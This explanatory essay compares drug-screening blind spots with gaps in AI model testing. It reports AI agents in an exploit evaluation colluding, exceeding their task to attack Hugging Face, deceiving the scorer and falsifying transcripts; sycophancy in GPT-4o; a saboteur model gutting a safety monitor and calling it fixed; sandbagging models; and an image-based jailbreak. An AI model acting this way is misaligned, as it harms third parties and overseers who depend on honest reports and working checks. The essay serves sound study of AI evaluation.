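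Cheaper tests have the same weakness. An immunoassay uses antibodies that bind to molecules of a particular shape. The antibodies for ordinary opioids mostly don't react to nitazenes, a group of strong synthetic opioids that became more common from 2019. Fentanyl test strips also miss them, according to the review *Nitazenes*. Someone who checks a drug with one of these strips could get a negative result and still take a dangerous opioid.

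A laboratory can also get a wrong match. Some drugs contain the same atoms in a different arrangement, so they have the same mass and may leave the column at almost the same time. Other substances in the blood can produce a signal that resembles a listed drug's.

Non-targeted analysis depends less on the list. The instrument records a broad range of signals instead of only those of chosen drugs, and analysts look for compounds that resemble a known family. *Collision-Induced Dissociation Studies of Synthetic Opioids for Non-targeted Analysis* describes how they can flag an unfamiliar compound this way, then confirm it once a standard exists. But naming the compound still usually requires a library of known ones. Even the non-target part of a New York wastewater programme searches several libraries, according to *Target and Nontarget Screening to Support Capacity Scaling for Substance Use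 Assessment*.

### Searching old samples again

A laboratory can also search the broad recordings again after it adds a drug to its library. Pan, Rasmussen and colleagues (2022) did this in *A New Strategy for Efficient Retrospective Data Analyses for Designer Benzodiazepines*, searching 13,514 data files from Danish drivers suspected of taking drugs between 2014 and 2020 for 47 designer or uncommon benzodiazepines, relatives of the sedative Valium.

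The researchers first set their filters using 13 common benzodiazepines. A separate, more precise test had already shown which samples contained these drugs, so they could count the mistakes. The filters removed 78% of the false matches and only 3% of the true ones. Searching all the files then took less than a minute.

It turned up 90 findings. The laboratory had reported 47 of them at the time and had not reported the other 43.

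| Drug | Reported at the time | Found only in the second search |
|---|---|---|
| Etizolam | 18 | 8 |
| Phenazepam | 11 | 2 |
| Flualprazolam | 3 | 5 |
| Diclazepam | 0 | 5 |
| Flubromazolam | 0 | 3 |
| Eleven others | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 47 | 43 |

The original screening caught at most 52% of these findings, assuming all 43 new ones are real. Most of the findings it caught were of drugs already under legal control before 2014. Nine of the 16 drugs in the results had never appeared in the laboratory's reports on these drivers.

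The library explains only part of this. Pan and colleagues give the signal strength for 41 of the missed findings, and 23 of those were too weak for the laboratory's normal threshold but strong enough for the lower one used in the second search. The other 18 were above the normal threshold, so a missing library entry is the most likely reason for most of them, though some may have been missed because the laboratory confirmed a drug only if the case required it.

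The 43 findings are also tentative. Nobody retested the blood to confirm them, and an earlier study of the same type rejected 26 of its 43 tentative findings after checking retention times. Pan and colleagues avoided that problem by searching only for drugs whose retention time the laboratory had measured. This made the matches more reliable, but the second search couldn't find a drug the laboratory had never handled. The true number of misses could therefore be higher than 43 or, if some of the matches are wrong, lower.

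In a 2013 American study, *Clinical Validation of a Highly Sensitive GC-MS Platform*, researchers separated the effect of the library from that of the instrument by reprocessing data that a hospital's usual instrument had recorded from 19 patients. New software alone raised the number of drugs reported by 15%, which could have been chance, while new software and a new library together raised it by 50%. The instrument had evidently recorded many drugs that the old library and software didn't report, though the study wasn't specifically about new drugs.

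The misses can affect public health. In *Hiding in plain sight*, Skinnider and his colleagues (2024) searched data from more than 12,000 old urine samples and discovered that fluorofentanyl, a synthetic opioid, had been spreading in the community undetected by existing screens. They bought standards to confirm some of their findings and used these to develop new clinical tests.

Laboratories can shorten the delay by sharing what they know. A laboratory used in a London hospital study updates its database at least weekly from European, British and American warning systems, according to *Comparison of Laboratory Confirmed Drugs in Acute Recreational Drug Toxicity Presentations*. *The nitazene epidemic in Estonia* reports that the state forensic laboratory could identify nitazenes before the country's first seizure of them in October 2019, because it had received reference samples through international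 cooperation. A drug that is new to one country is often already on another country's list, but sharing helps only after some laboratory has identified the drug.

### DNA orders and new molecules

Companies that make DNA to order screen the orders against known sequences of concern. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) found that thousands of AI-designed variants got past the screening software. After an update, the tools caught an average of 97% of the variants judged more likely to remain functional, according to *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, a report from the same project. Urbina and colleagues had already shown in 2022 that a generative model could propose toxic molecules absent from existing lists.

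### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began to release an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, or overly agreeable. Besides flattering people, it confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong.

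The update had gone through several kinds of checks.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed questions on subjects such as maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, and some high-stakes questions about suicide or health | Nothing that stopped the launch |
| User trial | Ratings, preferences and usage by a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
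| Expert testers | Open-ended conversations with OpenAI's own specialists | Some said the model felt slightly off |

None of the launch evaluations measured sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time, and its published rules for the model's behaviour discouraged flattery. Its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance on ChatGPT, but that work wasn't yet part of the launch process. Nobody had explicitly told the expert testers to look for flattery, and some testers were more worried about changes in tone and style.

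The user trial had a deeper problem because one of its measures was the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, which the update also used as a new training signal. If training teaches a model to win approval, the model will probably do better in a trial that counts approval, whether or not its answers are better for users. Suppose the new version gets a thumbs-up for 12% of its answers instead of 10%, but encourages a rash decision in one conversation out of 500. The trial would show a clear improvement, and a user who had just been told that quitting their job was a brilliant idea may well have given one of the thumbs-ups.

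A short trial also can't show what happens to people who use the model for months. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

OpenAI had also tested the individual changes in the update separately, and each had looked beneficial. It thinks that together they weakened the main training signal, which had been holding the flattery back. As an invented example, suppose a flattering answer loses 3 points on the main signal and gains 5 points on user feedback. With weights of 90% and 10%, flattery lowers the overall score by 2.2 points, so training discourages it. Two changes then each move 15 percentage points of weight from the main signal to user feedback. With either change alone, flattery still lowers the score by 1 point, so testing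 the changes separately would not reveal the problem. With both, flattery raises the score by 0.2 points, and training begins to encourage it.

Only some of OpenAI's expert testers noticed anything, and their doubts were vague. OpenAI had to decide whether those doubts justified delaying an update with good scores. It launched the update and later called this "the wrong call". That judgment is easier in hindsight. Testers probably have vague doubts about many updates that turn out fine, and OpenAI didn't publish how often that happens, so it is hard to say how much weight these doubts deserved.

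Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process. It promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality flaws as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the user trial looked good. It also planned to give more weight to the expert testers, let volunteers try some versions before release, and explain the known limitations of even small updates.

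This account doesn't mention any outside testers. OpenAI used outside red-teamers for frontier models and risky new products, and it had expected this update to be fairly subtle. An outside test for flattery might well have caught the problem, but only if OpenAI had thought a routine update worth testing.

### Agents that were supposed to work alone

ExploitGym, the evaluation behind the Hugging Face attack, measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. In each of its 898 tasks, an agent (a copy of the model working with software tools) has to break into a program and retrieve a hidden string of characters as proof. Like other tests of capability, it runs with the production safeguards off.

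In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to work in isolation found a way to leave messages for one another, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) wrote for METR. One agent, stuck on a task that couldn't be done, started the message board by asking for help. Within a few hours more than 50 had joined, and in five days the agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

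The agents soon organised themselves. One became a coordinator and sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to the coordinator. Agents also developed signals to ask others to wait or to veto a plan. Some risked failing their own task to run experiments whose results would help the others.

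Much of this effort went into deceiving the automated scorer. Many agents had already obtained the right string by cheating and believed the scorer would check how they got it, though OpenAI's version did not. According to Wijk and colleagues, the attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work, and its main purpose seems to have been to learn how the scorer operated. About 700 agents took part. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway to help the group, while a few agents refused.

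Impossible tasks seem to have been an important cause. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These tasks made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

ExploitGym's results could not have shown any of this, since it scores whether an agent returns the right string. The cooperation also undermined the evaluation, because when agents pool their discoveries, a success no longer shows what a single agent can do.

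OpenAI learned of the problem in other ways, and slowly.

| Date (2026) | What happened | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent left a note asking other agents for a missing file | None reported |
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and unauthorised internet access | The leaders who later handled the July outage didn't know the significance of this |
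| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to ExploitGym and a message board | On-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop |
| 4–5 July | Heavy activity by agents knocked out an internal service | OpenAI took the service offline, repaired it and resumed the evaluations on 7 July |
| 8–13 July | Agents set up a new message board, then attacked Hugging Face | None during the attack |
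| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that an intruder had got in | OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer |
| 19–20 July | Another security alert led back to ExploitGym | OpenAI stopped the evaluation and connected it to the attack |

About ten weeks passed between the first note and the discovery that OpenAI's own agents were responsible. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI conceded in its technical report that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

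OpenAI also had automated monitors that might have helped. It used them to read the written reasoning of agents in much of its training and internal coding work, but did not run them on these evaluations. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. The monitors it had in July may have done worse, because OpenAI improved their ability to spot this sort of behaviour while investigating the incident.

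The company has since required monitoring when its most capable models use tools in evaluations. It also built a new evaluation of whether a model tries to compromise the surrounding systems while working on ExploitGym. Such a test can show whether the same failure has returned but can miss a similar one, as the UK AISI result on Astra showed.

### Three kinds of miss

The cases differ in what the tester would have needed to catch the problem. A hazard can be *unlisted*, meaning nobody has written it down as something to look for. It can be *known but untested*, meaning people have discussed it but no test covers it. Or a test for it can exist but run in the *wrong setting*, where the hazard doesn't show up or the tester can't see it.

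| Case | Kind of miss |
|---|---|
| Designer drugs with strong signals in the Danish files | Probably unlisted in that laboratory, though some were known elsewhere |
| Designer drugs with weak signals in the same files | Wrong setting, because the threshold was too high |
| Nitazenes on a fentanyl test strip | Known but untested |
| DNA variants before the software update | Unlisted, though related sequences were on the list |
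| Flattery in GPT-4o | Known but untested |
| Cooperation among agents in ExploitGym | Unlisted at first, then known but untested |

GPT-4o is the clearest case of a missing test. Flattery was a familiar problem that OpenAI's own rules discouraged, and the company could start adding a test for it within days. The test setting was also partly at fault, because a brief trial that measured users' approval was poorly suited to detecting harm from flattery.

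The Hugging Face incident is harder to classify. Cheating on evaluations was well known, and OpenAI had been trying to prevent it for years, but hundreds of agents organising an attack was new. OpenAI called it the first known case of its kind, and one of the investigators admitted in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that it was a surprise. But by late May some people at OpenAI had seen agents exchanging messages, and on 27 June the staff on call had linked the message board to ExploitGym. From then on, staff knew about the cooperation, even if nobody had predicted where it would lead. The incident was also partly a problem of the wrong setting, since OpenAI had monitors but was running them elsewhere.

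The setting also affects how often the behaviour appears. OpenAI found that the standard ChatGPT instructions and software around the model could reduce its tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. A behaviour that occurs in half of all runs without these protections might occur in fewer than one run in 200 with them. A tester who ran 100 trials of the protected version would have at least a 60% chance of never seeing it. The lower rate is the relevant one for customers, but the danger to OpenAI's staff and others on the internet came from the unprotected version, which was already running.

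Each kind of miss has a different remedy. If a hazard is known but untested, someone has to write a test and let the result affect the launch decision. If a test was run in the wrong setting, its conditions have to change, for example by lowering a threshold or running a longer trial. Only a hazard that isn't on the list requires testers to search without one. The first two kinds account for a good part of the misses here, and they can be fixed without anyone having to imagine a new danger.

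A better test would not have solved everything, because in both cases people at OpenAI had noticed something wrong before the harm occurred, and the company decided to carry on. Specialists had doubts about GPT-4o, and security staff had traced the alert in June to its source.

### How far does the comparison hold?

In both drug testing and AI testing, a clean report means that nothing matched the list. The list also affects what gets past it. Drug makers alter a molecule because laboratories can detect the original. At OpenAI, training that rewarded approval produced flattery, a fault that was likely to count as a success in the user trial, although nobody there was trying to evade a test for it.

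The comparison is weaker when the tester has to identify what was found. A drug has a fixed mass, and a second laboratory can check it against a pure standard. Flattery has no such standard, so two reasonable people may disagree about whether an answer is supportive or sycophantic. The same model may also flatter one user and contradict another. Once a drug is in the library, the test can detect it in any later sample that contains enough of it, but a test for flattery may miss the form it takes in the next model.

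Old samples are also more informative than old transcripts. A driver's blood contains whatever the driver took, so the recording can include drugs that nobody was looking for. A transcript shows only what a model did in the situation the tester chose, so if no tester has talked to the model as an angry or frightened user would, no saved transcript will show how it treats one. The ExploitGym transcripts were unusually informative because the agents had days to act on their own.

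Unlike blood, an AI system can also tamper with its own test results. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about 7%. The falsified parts they saw were small experiments, and the agents' reasoning suggested that the aim was to deceive the scorer rather than people. But the investigators couldn't rule out having missed more skilful cases.

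For these reasons, the Danish result of 43 misses among 90 findings can't be used to estimate the share of hazards that AI tests miss. It depends on one laboratory, its library and its threshold. The method behind it is more useful, because a developer or tester that keeps its transcripts, and not only the scores, can search them again whenever somebody identifies a new failure. OpenAI did this after the attack, and Anthropic did it when it looked for break-ins during outside cyber evaluations.

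## How can testers look for hazards that nobody has listed?

Testers can explore a model without a checklist, have software explore it for them, or use what they have found to estimate how much they have missed. The earlier example of 1,000 models assumed a search that catches a quarter of the unlisted hazards. The share that real searches catch is hard to estimate because nobody knows how many hazards there were to find.

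### Experts without a checklist

By October 2024, Microsoft's AI red team had examined more than 100 products. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) explains that benchmarks can't replace red teaming because they measure harms that people have already defined. A model with new abilities may cause harms that nobody yet understands.

The team starts with a harm someone could suffer and works backwards to the ways it could happen. It considers what the system can do and where people will use it. For example, a model can do more damage summarising patient records than helping a novelist.

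Because newer models might be more persuasive, the team investigated whether a criminal could use one to run scams. Testers got a model to play the scammer and gave it information about persuasion techniques. They then connected it to software that turns speech into text and text into speech. The resulting system could hold a spoken conversation with a victim without any human scammer. The hazard came from combining parts that were already available, so a test that scored the model's written answers one at a time could easily have missed it.

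In another case, a model that reads images usually refused typed requests for help with illegal activities but often complied when the testers put the instructions inside a picture. Once the team has defined a new kind of harm, it can write tests for it.

Bullwinkel and colleagues can't say what share of hazards the team finds, because the team doesn't know which ones it failed to think of. Experts also tend to look for the harms they know from their own field, as OpenAI acknowledged about the people it chose to test GPT-4. Free exploration takes more time than an outside tester with four days has.

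Few developers promise this kind of search. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the documents in which 12 companies explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. One criterion was a commitment to look for unknown risks before release, using both company staff and outsiders. Another was monitoring for new risks after release. A score of 0% means the document doesn't mention the subject, and 10% means it barely does.

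| Developer | Search for unknown risks before release | Monitoring for new risks after release |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 10% | 5% |
| G42 | 7% | 25% |
| NVIDIA | 7% | 5% |
| Meta | 0% | 63% |
| Cohere | 0% | 25% |
| Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI | 0% each | 10% each |
| Anthropic and xAI | 0% each | 5% each |
| Magic and Naver | 0% each | 0% each |

These scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more than it promises. Microsoft scored zero for searching before release even though its red team does exactly that. But without a commitment, a company can drop the search when a launch is running late, and outsiders have no promise to hold it to. (SaferAI, the organisation behind the review, also helped G42 write its framework.)

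### Hiding a flaw to test the searchers

Researchers can measure how often a search succeeds by running it on a model whose flaw somebody else already knows. In the best-known experiment of this kind, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers during training, and not to reveal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective.

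*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams in the experiment found what the model was hiding. The team that failed had the least access. One technique from the experiment is to make the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. A model that has learned to hide something as the assistant may still reveal it when writing as the user. Another technique is to drop the chat format and have the model continue plain text.

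Three of the four teams succeeded, but this isn't a general detection rate because all four were looking for the same flaw in the same model. The experiment also included no harmless model, so it didn't test whether teams would report a flaw that wasn't there.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting instructions. A researcher who didn't know which models were the saboteurs then had two hours to study the results.

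He classified all five correctly. He was more than 97% confident that the saboteurs were trying to sabotage the company, and put the probability below 50% for each harmless model. In one transcript, an engineer asked a model to fix a crashing safety monitor. The model emptied the monitor's lists of warning signs and reported that the monitor was fixed.

The automated auditor alone would have exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It usually flagged the other two in its notes on individual transcripts but left those warnings out of its summary report. The harmless models' average scores were also just as high as the saboteurs'. The researcher found the evidence by reading the transcripts with the worst scores.

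The test was easy in some respects. The saboteurs had not been trained in concealment, and one wrote in its reasoning that it had a hidden goal. The researcher also knew that he was looking for sabotage, so the hazard was already on his list. Five models are also too few to estimate error rates precisely. By the 95% standard used earlier for clean results, finding all three saboteurs is compatible with a sensitivity as low as 37%, and clearing both of the other models with a false-alarm rate as high as 78%.

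In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), testers examined five models that another team had built to mislead them. At first they classified only one correctly and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones. A warning from a method that flags every harmless model gives a developer no reason to delay a release.

### Software that does the searching

People can play each auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. An AI agent can start again with no memory of the last attempt, so researchers can run it many times and measure how often it succeeds.

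Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, describes an agent that tried to solve the game Marks and colleagues had set their human teams. It succeeded in 13% of runs. It often stuck to an early idea, so Anthropic ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. The most useful tools were a search of the model's training data and methods for inspecting its internal activity. Outside testers can seldom use either on a closed model. Anthropic had developed the agent on this game, so it may do worse on others.

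A second agent holds hundreds of conversations at once and looks for anything worrying. It found 7 of 10 behaviours that researchers had planted in test models, although a person had to go through the many suspicious transcripts it produced. Anthropic also used it on Claude Opus 4 before release and found behaviours that nobody had planted, including a drift towards spiritual language in long conversations, which Anthropic called the "spiritual bliss" attractor state. That drift isn't obviously dangerous, but a list of known hazards would miss this kind of behaviour.

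AuditBench is a much larger comparison. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One model favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, for example, and another gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. The agent could make ten guesses per run, and the run counted as a success if any was right.

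With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which had another AI model write many varied texts for the suspect model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. The results depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the suspect model. On the hardest models, which had learned the behaviour from example conversations and had the strongest training against admitting to it, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

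These success rates probably overstate how useful the agent would be. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the researchers couldn't measure how often the agent would wrongly report a problem in a harmless model. Even when one of the agent's ten guesses is right, many of the others are wrong, and a developer that received ten guesses about a real model would have to check them all.

A preset list can narrow a search that is meant to be open. In one set of runs, the agent could read conversations from Petri, an automated auditing tool that had used a standard set of 106 starting instructions, mostly about opportunities for sabotage. The agent's success rate fell to 30.9%. When it read Petri's summaries, it questioned the model only about a third as often as it did without them. In half of those runs, it used its questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation.

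In the other case, the model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the answers that the automatic check expected. An inspection of the model's internal activity pointed towards competitive programming, but the agent went on to ask general questions about puzzles and code and didn't think of the right explanation. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking a suspicion is much easier than coming up with the right one.

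According to *ANCHOR* (2026), automated auditors can also make a model look safer than it is in tests of misuse. They may refuse to play a malicious user, or play one too weakly to draw out the harm.

### Forecasting rare failures

A search can also miss a hazard that is too rare to appear in a small test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates such risks from how close the model came to failing.

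For each prompt, they measure the probability that the model gives a harmful answer. A prompt that draws a refusal nearly every time may still have a probability of one in a million. Most of the danger comes from the few worst prompts. As the number of prompts $n$ grows, the probability $p_n$ for the worst of them tends to follow a regular pattern:

$$-\log p_n = C\,n^{-k}.$$

Here $C$ and $k$ are constants that the researchers estimate from the ten worst prompts in the test. Under this formula, every tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks the exponent of the probability by the same factor. In an invented example, the worst of 100 prompts produces a harmful answer once in $10^6$ attempts, and the worst of 1,000 does so once in $10^4$. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4, so it should fall by a third again with each further tenfold increase.

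| Number of prompts | Exponent | Harmful answers from the worst prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (tested) | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.67 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.78 | about 1 in 60 |

A tester who tried each of the 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly see no harmful answer. But according to the forecast, one of the next 99,000 prompts will probably produce one if someone tries it a few dozen times.

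Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all the sample sizes and models they tried for this type of forecast, 72% of forecasts were that close. This is a wide margin, since a forecast of 1% could mean anything from 0.1% to 10%. But forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than ones that are too high, and the method's forecasts were too low only 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

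Testers have to name a harmful behaviour before they can measure its probability, so the method can't discover an unlisted hazard, though it can show that a listed one has triggers nobody has tried. It also assumes that later prompts come from the same source as the tested ones, whereas real attackers change their approach when they fail. The largest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many prompts as the test, but a popular service receives billions of requests.

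Outside testers would also need grey-box access to the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word. Without those probabilities, they have to run every prompt hundreds of times.

### Estimating what remains unfound

Two older statistical methods use the pattern of past discoveries to estimate what a search has missed. They don't require anyone to describe the missing hazards.

Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good developed one of them from their codebreaking work in the Second World War. Suppose testers have collected 400 failures of a model and sorted them into types. Twenty of the failures are the only example of their type. The Good-Turing estimate of the probability that the next failure will be of a new type is

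$$\frac{20}{400} = 5\%.$$

If one of the 400 failures is removed at random, the chance that its type doesn't appear among the other 399 is exactly 20 in 400. The next failure the testers find is in much the same position as the one removed, so the chance that its type is new is about the same.

If a model fails once in 1,000 conversations and has a million conversations a day, it will fail about 1,000 times on the first day. If 5% of those failures are of types that the testers had never seen, there will be about 50 such failures that day.

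The estimate depends on how testers sort the failures, so they should settle the sorting rules before they count. If they put all 400 into ten broad types such as "deception", every type will have many examples and the estimate will be zero. The estimate does not measure how serious a new type would be, and it applies only to further failures found in the same way. If all 400 came from biology questions, the 5% does not apply to failures in hacking or in conversations with distressed users.

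The other method, capture and recapture, comes from counting wild animals. Ecologists catch some fish, mark them and release them, then see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Two teams of testers who work separately can do the same with flaws. Suppose the first team finds 30 flaws, the second finds 24, and 12 are on both teams' lists. The first team has found half of the second team's flaws. If that is typical, it has found half of all the flaws, so there are about 60:

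$$\frac{30 \times 24}{12} = 60.$$

Between them, the teams have found $30 + 24 - 12 = 42$ different flaws, which leaves about 18 unfound.

This only works if one team finding a flaw doesn't change the chance that the other finds it. Teams that share a list break that condition, because both tend to find the listed flaws and miss the rest. The more they rely on the list, the more complete their search appears. Suppose there are 60 flaws, but the teams have 20 in common instead of 12 because they used the same database of known attacks. The formula now gives $30 \times 24 / 20 = 36$ flaws. The teams have found 34 between them, so only 2 seem to remain, when the true number is 26.

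Flaws that are easy for everyone to find also make the estimate too low. If one team concentrates on biology and the other on hacking, the estimate will be much too high because they will find few of the same flaws. The estimate is most reliable when both teams examine the same kinds of hazard with different methods and don't compare notes until they finish.

Developers could try this with little extra testing. CAISI and UK AISI both attacked the safeguards of OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025, but the companies' accounts don't say how many findings the two institutes had in common. The method would also require that the institutes worked separately and that someone decide when two reports describe the same flaw. Even then, it would be safest to treat the result as a minimum, since testers with similar training tend to miss the same things.

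### Releasing in stages

Some failures will appear only in real use. A developer can limit how many people these failures affect through a staged release, in which a small group gets the model first and more people get it later if nothing goes wrong.

Suppose a model does something harmful once in 100,000 conversations, and somebody notices and reports one in five of these cases.

| Stage | Conversations | Expected harmful cases | Chance of at least one report |
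|---|---|---|---|
| Selected partners | 20,000 | 0.2 | 4% |
| 1% of users, one day | 1 million | 10 | 86% |
| All users, one day | 100 million | 1,000 | nearly 100% |

The partners will probably see nothing. The second stage will probably expose the problem after about ten harmful cases, whereas an immediate release to everyone would cause about 1,000 on the first day. Staging can prevent most of the harm, but some people must still encounter the failure before the developer learns of it. They may not have agreed to that, and the victim may be someone who has never used the model.

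The selected partners may also differ from later users. OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 Sol to trusted organisations, which are unlikely to include a scammer or a lonely teenager. Such partners can find accidents in ordinary work much more easily than deliberate misuse. A developer could better predict what will happen at the next stage by applying the forecasting method of Jones and colleagues to the prompts from each stage. They also suggest using it after release to monitor how close a model is to giving a harmful answer.

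Monitoring works poorly for harm that users enjoy or that builds up slowly. Many people liked the flattering version of GPT-4o, so they had little reason to report it. Attackers also don't want to report a successful jailbreak. For the worst hazards, even one case is too many, because withdrawing a model doesn't take back weapon instructions that somebody has already copied. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't withdraw the model at all.

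Companies still commit more readily to monitoring for new risks after release than to searching for them beforehand. Of the 12 frameworks that Stelling and colleagues reviewed, ten earned some credit for monitoring and three for searching in advance. Most scores were very low on both.

A failure in use can at least become a test for later models, as the Hugging Face attack and the Mythos 5 break-in did. Testers can change the wording, tools and setting so that the test covers more than the original incident.

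AI agents can do part of this work. In Anthropic's 2025 experiments, an agent wrote tests for behaviours that researchers had described to it, and in 88% of runs the test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. Most of the agent's failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours, which people are also most likely to overlook.

### Testing for effects

A tester can measure the effects of using a model instead of looking for known items. Drug laboratories can do something similar by exposing cells that carry the opioid receptor to a sample and checking whether the receptor responds. This test can detect a nitazene that isn't in any library, because it depends on what the drug does rather than its exact structure. It can't identify the drug, and it misses drugs that act on other receptors.

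When an AI agent is tested in a simulated network, testers can check whether anything changed outside the permitted systems without having to predict how the agent would get out. At OpenAI, a security tool, rather than a test for cooperation among agents, led staff to the message board in June 2026.

To assess the risk of misuse, testers can compare how well people do a task with and without the model's help. The comparison includes every way the model might help, even ways that no specialist thought to ask about. Testers still have to choose the task, and for biological weapons they can use only a harmless substitute, so the result depends on how closely the substitute resembles the real task.

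Effects on ordinary users are harder to measure because they can be small and slow. Suppose 1% of users make a rash decision in a given month, and a flattering model raises this to 1.5%. A tester would need to follow about 7,700 people with the model and 7,700 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In a service with 100 million users, the same difference would mean half a million extra rash decisions a month.

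Testers who look for effects still need a list, because someone has to decide which effects to measure. OpenAI's trial of the flattering update measured the wrong effect. But a list of effects can be much shorter than a list of causes, and it should go out of date more slowly. For example, a tester who watches for unauthorised access doesn't have to know every way to break into a computer.

The method is most useful before release when testers can safely produce the whole effect in a simulation. This is possible for a break-in on an isolated network, provided the isolation holds, but not for an epidemic.
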